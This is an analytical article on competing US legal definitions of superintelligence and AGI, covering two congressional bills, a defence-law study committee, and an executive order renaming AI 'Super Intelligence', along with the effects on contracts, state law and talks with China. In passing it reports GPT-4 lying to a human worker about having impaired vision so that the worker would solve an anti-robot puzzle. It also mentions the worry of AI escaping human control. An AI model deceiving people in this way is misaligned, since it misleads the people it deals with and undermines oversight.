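- working alone for long periods, in open-ended settings, towards broad goals
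- matching or exceeding human mental performance across most domains or tasks
- potentially changing or improving itself in ways that could plausibly get round human control and pose unprecedented risks to humanity

The second condition is looser than researchers' usual definition of superintelligence. A system that merely matched people in most mental work would meet it, although most researchers would call that system AGI.

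Under this wording, whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra qualifies depends largely on an official's judgement. Astra can work alone for days, which arguably meets the first condition. Brockman believes it is AGI, and anyone who agrees would more or less have to accept that it meets the second. An official who wanted reliable work would disagree, because Astra's success rate falls quickly as tasks get longer. The third condition includes the words "potentially" and "plausibly", so a model that writes software and helps to train other models might meet it without ever having altered itself.

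Classifying Astra this way would have few immediate consequences, because the bill does not ban superintelligence. Its main duties fall on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, who would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing a model or pay at least $1 million a day. The department would also report to Congress on how to prevent or manage superintelligence, with nationalisation among the options. The compute threshold therefore determines which companies have duties. Officials would use the definition of superintelligence to know what to look for, so a vague definition does limited harm.

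### The Sanders–Casar ban

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed an outright ban on superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the ban would apply to AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity.

Whether any current model exceeds human cognition "across domains" depends on how many domains the phrase requires. No model qualifies if it means all of them, since even Astra often fails at long tasks. But if several are enough, a model that outperforms most people in mathematics, programming and translation could already be illegal.

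The ability to destroy humanity is a separate criterion, so a system could meet it without being generally intelligent. A specialised program for designing viruses might qualify even if it could not write a sentence. But nobody can run an experiment to find out whether a system has this ability. Officials would have to infer it from smaller tests, and companies would dispute the inference.

Casar also pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. If one of these is enough for a system to be banned, a literal reading would cover many existing models.

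*Uplift* means making somebody better at a task than they would have been without the system, so it depends on what other resources they have. A chatbot that explains undergraduate chemistry helps a person with no textbook much more than one with a library. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added protections because it could not rule out that the model would give serious uplift to people with basic technical training who were trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

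Deception is an even easier threshold to meet. During tests in 2023, GPT-4 told a human worker that it had impaired vision so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots. Any model that can write a convincing scam email has the capacity to deceive, whether or not it does so unprompted.

Self-modification could cover a research system that retrains itself, which is presumably what the sponsors fear, but also a coding assistant that edits its own instruction file or a spam filter that adjusts itself whenever someone marks a message as junk.

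The sponsors have a good reason to look for early signs, because a ban that applied only to a finished superintelligence might come too late to enforce. But wording that covers the early signs also covers harmless systems. The law could reduce this problem with narrower tests that measure weapons uplift against what a person can do with a search engine, count only deception that nobody asked for, and exempt changes that a person has approved.

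The bill's other restrictions don't depend on the word superintelligence. The bill would pause development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems.

Some people in the technology industry objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI risks, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

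### AGI in defence legislation

Congress has put AGI into law, but only as something to study. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, an annual military policy law, required the Pentagon to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must examine technologies that could lead to AGI, track adversaries' progress towards it, and work out how the armed forces should adopt and oversee advanced systems.

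No company's legal duties change if the committee concludes that a particular system is AGI. A broad understanding of the term is useful to the committee because it is supposed to look at technologies whose results nobody can yet predict. A broad understanding would cause problems in a law like the Sanders–Casar bill, which could make a company's product illegal.

### From a speech to an executive order

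The day before Sanders and Casar presented their bill, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. The poll did not offer the option of keeping the old name, and the order cites no other consultation.

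Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), on 29 September, and the administration presented it alongside its accord with AI companies. At the event, Vice President JD Vance praised the policy of working with these companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

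### What agencies must rename

The order directs executive agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official letters, public statements, websites, reports, policy papers and other documents that are not statutes. Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes the order's policy that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms "in any applicable setting".

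The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary standards for AI, soon announced that it was updating its communications, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members also include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

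The order leaves the wording of existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants unchanged. The president can tell agencies how to write their letters, but only Congress can change a statute. An agency that wants to change a regulation must usually publish a proposal and consider public comments, and changing a contract normally requires the other party's consent. The order therefore applies only "to the maximum extent permitted by law".

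That limit also protects some names. For example, a federal statute refers to the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, so an agency describing the committee's work on SI may have to use an official title containing the words the agency is supposed to avoid.

### The borrowed definition of AI

The order temporarily gives SI the existing federal definition of AI instead of a new one. That definition, in 15 U.S.C. § 9401, comes from a 2020 law on AI research. It describes AI as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for a given set of "human-defined objectives". Such systems perceive an environment, turn what they perceive into models through automated analysis, and use those models to work out options.

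A modern spam filter easily fits this definition. People give it the objective of keeping junk out of an inbox. It builds a model from earlier messages, predicts whether a new one is junk and moves it accordingly. A filter that only blocks a fixed list of words might fall outside the definition, because it builds no model through automated analysis.

A spam filter fits the government's current definition of super intelligence more clearly than the systems that worry Sanders do. A superintelligence that had escaped control and pursued its own goals would no longer obviously be working towards "human-defined objectives", although a lawyer could argue that people had set its objectives during training.

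The table compares the order with the two bills.

| Text | What counts | Consequence | Present systems it could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Autonomy, human-level ability in most domains and potential self-modification, all together | Study and options for Congress | GPT-6 Astra, on a generous reading |
| Sanders–Casar bill, superintelligence | Exceeding human cognition across domains, or being able to destroy humanity | Ban | None, on a strict reading |
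| Sanders–Casar bill, precursors | Weapons uplift, deception, self-modification | Ban | Many leading models, on a literal reading |
| Executive Order 14434 | Everything that federal law defines as AI in § 9401 | A new name | Most AI, including spam filters |

### The missing statutory definition

Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition of superintelligence. He also had to consider changes to the statutory definition of AI and recommend any further action by the president. By 5 December the White House did not appear to have published a proposal, though Kratsios may have submitted one privately.

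Wiley expects the proposal to build on Kratsios's speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September. In it, he emphasised economic growth and scientific discovery, described American work on model testing and cybersecurity, and argued against new international bodies that might hold back innovation. These policy aims indicate little about which systems a definition would include. Wiley also names laws that Congress might have to adapt, including the CHIPS and Science Act and the statutes behind NIST's standards work and federal AI research.

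If Kratsios keeps the present scope and changes only the name, companies will mostly have to revise forms and policies. A narrower definition would matter more. If Congress defined SI as systems that exceed people in most domains and replaced "AI" with "SI" throughout federal law, existing programmes would lose their legal basis for dealing with hiring software or medical imaging, which the definition would not cover. Companies that make those systems might welcome less government attention, but researchers who depend on federal AI grants would not.

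Congress could also keep "AI" as the general term and add "SI" for the most advanced systems. This would change existing law the least, but "SI" would then refer to all AI in the executive branch and only to the most advanced systems in statutes.

A change to § 9401 would not reach every federal law. The defence authorisation act for 2019 has a separate definition of AI, which includes systems that learn from data and systems designed to think or act like a human. Other federal laws refer to that definition, so Kratsios would have to address both definitions if he wanted a single one.

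### Reasons for the new name and objections to it

The administration's main reason is that the term "artificial intelligence" no longer fits the technology. The computer scientist John McCarthy used the term in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College. According to the order, the most advanced systems now go beyond copying or automating separate parts of human thinking and help people do things in science and medicine that were previously impossible.

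The capabilities are real, but the argument supports a new name only for frontier systems. The order applies the name to everything in the old definition, including software that only automates one small task. Trump is right that "artificial" sounds fake to some people, but McCarthy used it to mean intelligence that people had built.

In *'Super Intelligence'*, Croxton (2026) points out that Trump was trying to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. Researchers now have to explain which meaning of the term they intend, whereas they could have ignored a word the government had invented.

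Other critics think the name serves the companies that sell AI. Novaknown's *Trump Made Big Tech's 'Super Intelligence' Pitch Official* (2026) quotes the news site Axios, which described an effort by Trump and technology executives to "shed AI's toxic branding". It also cites a poll in which 68% of respondents backed a bill to slow AI down. Meta had already named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. The copy of the order that Trump posted online also carried the signatures of Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Elon Musk and Brockman.

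The signatures are good evidence that the industry was content with the name, or at least unwilling to object in public. Novaknown's other evidence is weaker. Trump's accounts bought between $5 million and $25 million of Meta shares on 21 August, about a month before his UN speech. The purchase creates a conflict of interest in AI policy generally, but changing the vocabulary in government letters would do little for Meta's profits.

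On 8 October, the day the purchase became public, Trump posted that anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" is "THE ENEMY!" The post has no legal force, and the order binds no one outside the executive branch.

### What happens to a ban

The order does not weaken the definitions in the two bills, because a statute can define a word for its own purposes, and courts apply that definition even if agencies use the word differently. If Sanders and Casar's bill passed, the government could not defend an illegal model on the grounds that it also uses "super intelligence" to describe spam filters.

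If Congress adopted the order's broad meaning as the general federal definition, a later bill that banned "super intelligence" without defining it could cover most AI software. A court would probably try to avoid such an absurd result, but legislators would be safer listing the abilities they want to prohibit.

The effect on public debate may be larger. Trump told the General Assembly, speaking of the race with China, that "whoever wins superintelligence wins." A listener who takes the word in that sense will think Sanders's ban would mean giving up AI altogether. Sanders and Casar would have to explain in every speech that they do not mean the software people use at work. Polls also become harder to interpret, because two people who support "limits on superintelligence" may have different technologies in mind.

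Officials who worry about extremely capable systems have the same problem. The Super Intelligence Force deals with advanced AI, but the order defines SI to include nearly every kind of AI. A department that needs to warn the president about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense will have to describe it at length or use another term.

### State laws and contracts that still say "AI"

In *AI by any other name* (2026), Dickey advises companies to focus on managing two vocabularies that may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in others. Federal guidance will use "SI", while state laws, contracts and most companies' internal policies will continue to use "AI".

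The order cannot amend state law, so California's SB 53 still applies to a developer whose model crosses 10^26 FLOP, whatever a federal agency calls that model. A future federal statute could override state laws, however. The Great American AI Act, for instance, would have suspended state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. If a similar bill used the term SI instead, the definition Kratsios had to propose could determine which state laws it overrode. Under the broad meaning, these might include rules on ordinary hiring software as well as those on frontier models, while the narrow meaning might leave almost all state laws in place because no existing model clearly exceeds people in every domain.

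New contracts need attention sooner. If a federal agency asks bidders to list any SI in their products, a small firm that sells software for ranking job applications might answer "none" because it knows the term from news about runaway machines. That answer would be wrong under the order's definition, and the firm might later have to explain why it failed to disclose its main product. Wiley also warns that federal language may diverge from industry standards and companies' compliance programmes, which use the older term.

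The parties can avoid this by defining SI in the contract. A reference to § 9401 works for now, but they should specify whether it means the text at signing or the text as later amended. If Congress narrowed the definition halfway through a five-year contract, using the text at signing would preserve a supplier's duty to report on its software, which the amended text could end.

### Talks with China

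The week Trump announced the new name, he received China's president, Xi Jinping, on a state visit to Washington. Sanders called for the two presidents to cooperate on restricting AI and banning superintelligence. Sanders's bill would require the new department and the State Department to seek international agreements to that effect. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wanted an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

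Suppose the two governments promised never to deploy a superintelligence that a person could not switch off. If the word had its research meaning, the promise would restrict neither government today, because neither has such a system. If it had the meaning used by the American executive branch, the promise would apply to most military and commercial software that makes predictions, which neither government is likely to have intended. Each could later accuse the other of breaking the agreement while believing it had kept its own side.

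Translation adds to the problem because Chinese has separate terms for artificial intelligence (*réngōng zhìnéng*) and superintelligence (*chāojí zhìnéng*). If translators render "SI" literally, the Chinese version of an agreement will concern hypothetical machines, while the English version will concern AI in general. Translating "SI" as *réngōng zhìnéng* would make the two versions match, but only as long as American officials keep using the term as the order requires.

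Negotiators can avoid this problem by leaving out the word "superintelligence" and specifying an amount of training compute or a particular ability instead. Inspections of the kind Khanna proposed would need such a measure anyway, because inspectors must know which models to examine. The word would still complicate a general ban. Trump told the General Assembly that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, and in the terms his administration uses, a treaty against superintelligence sounds like one.
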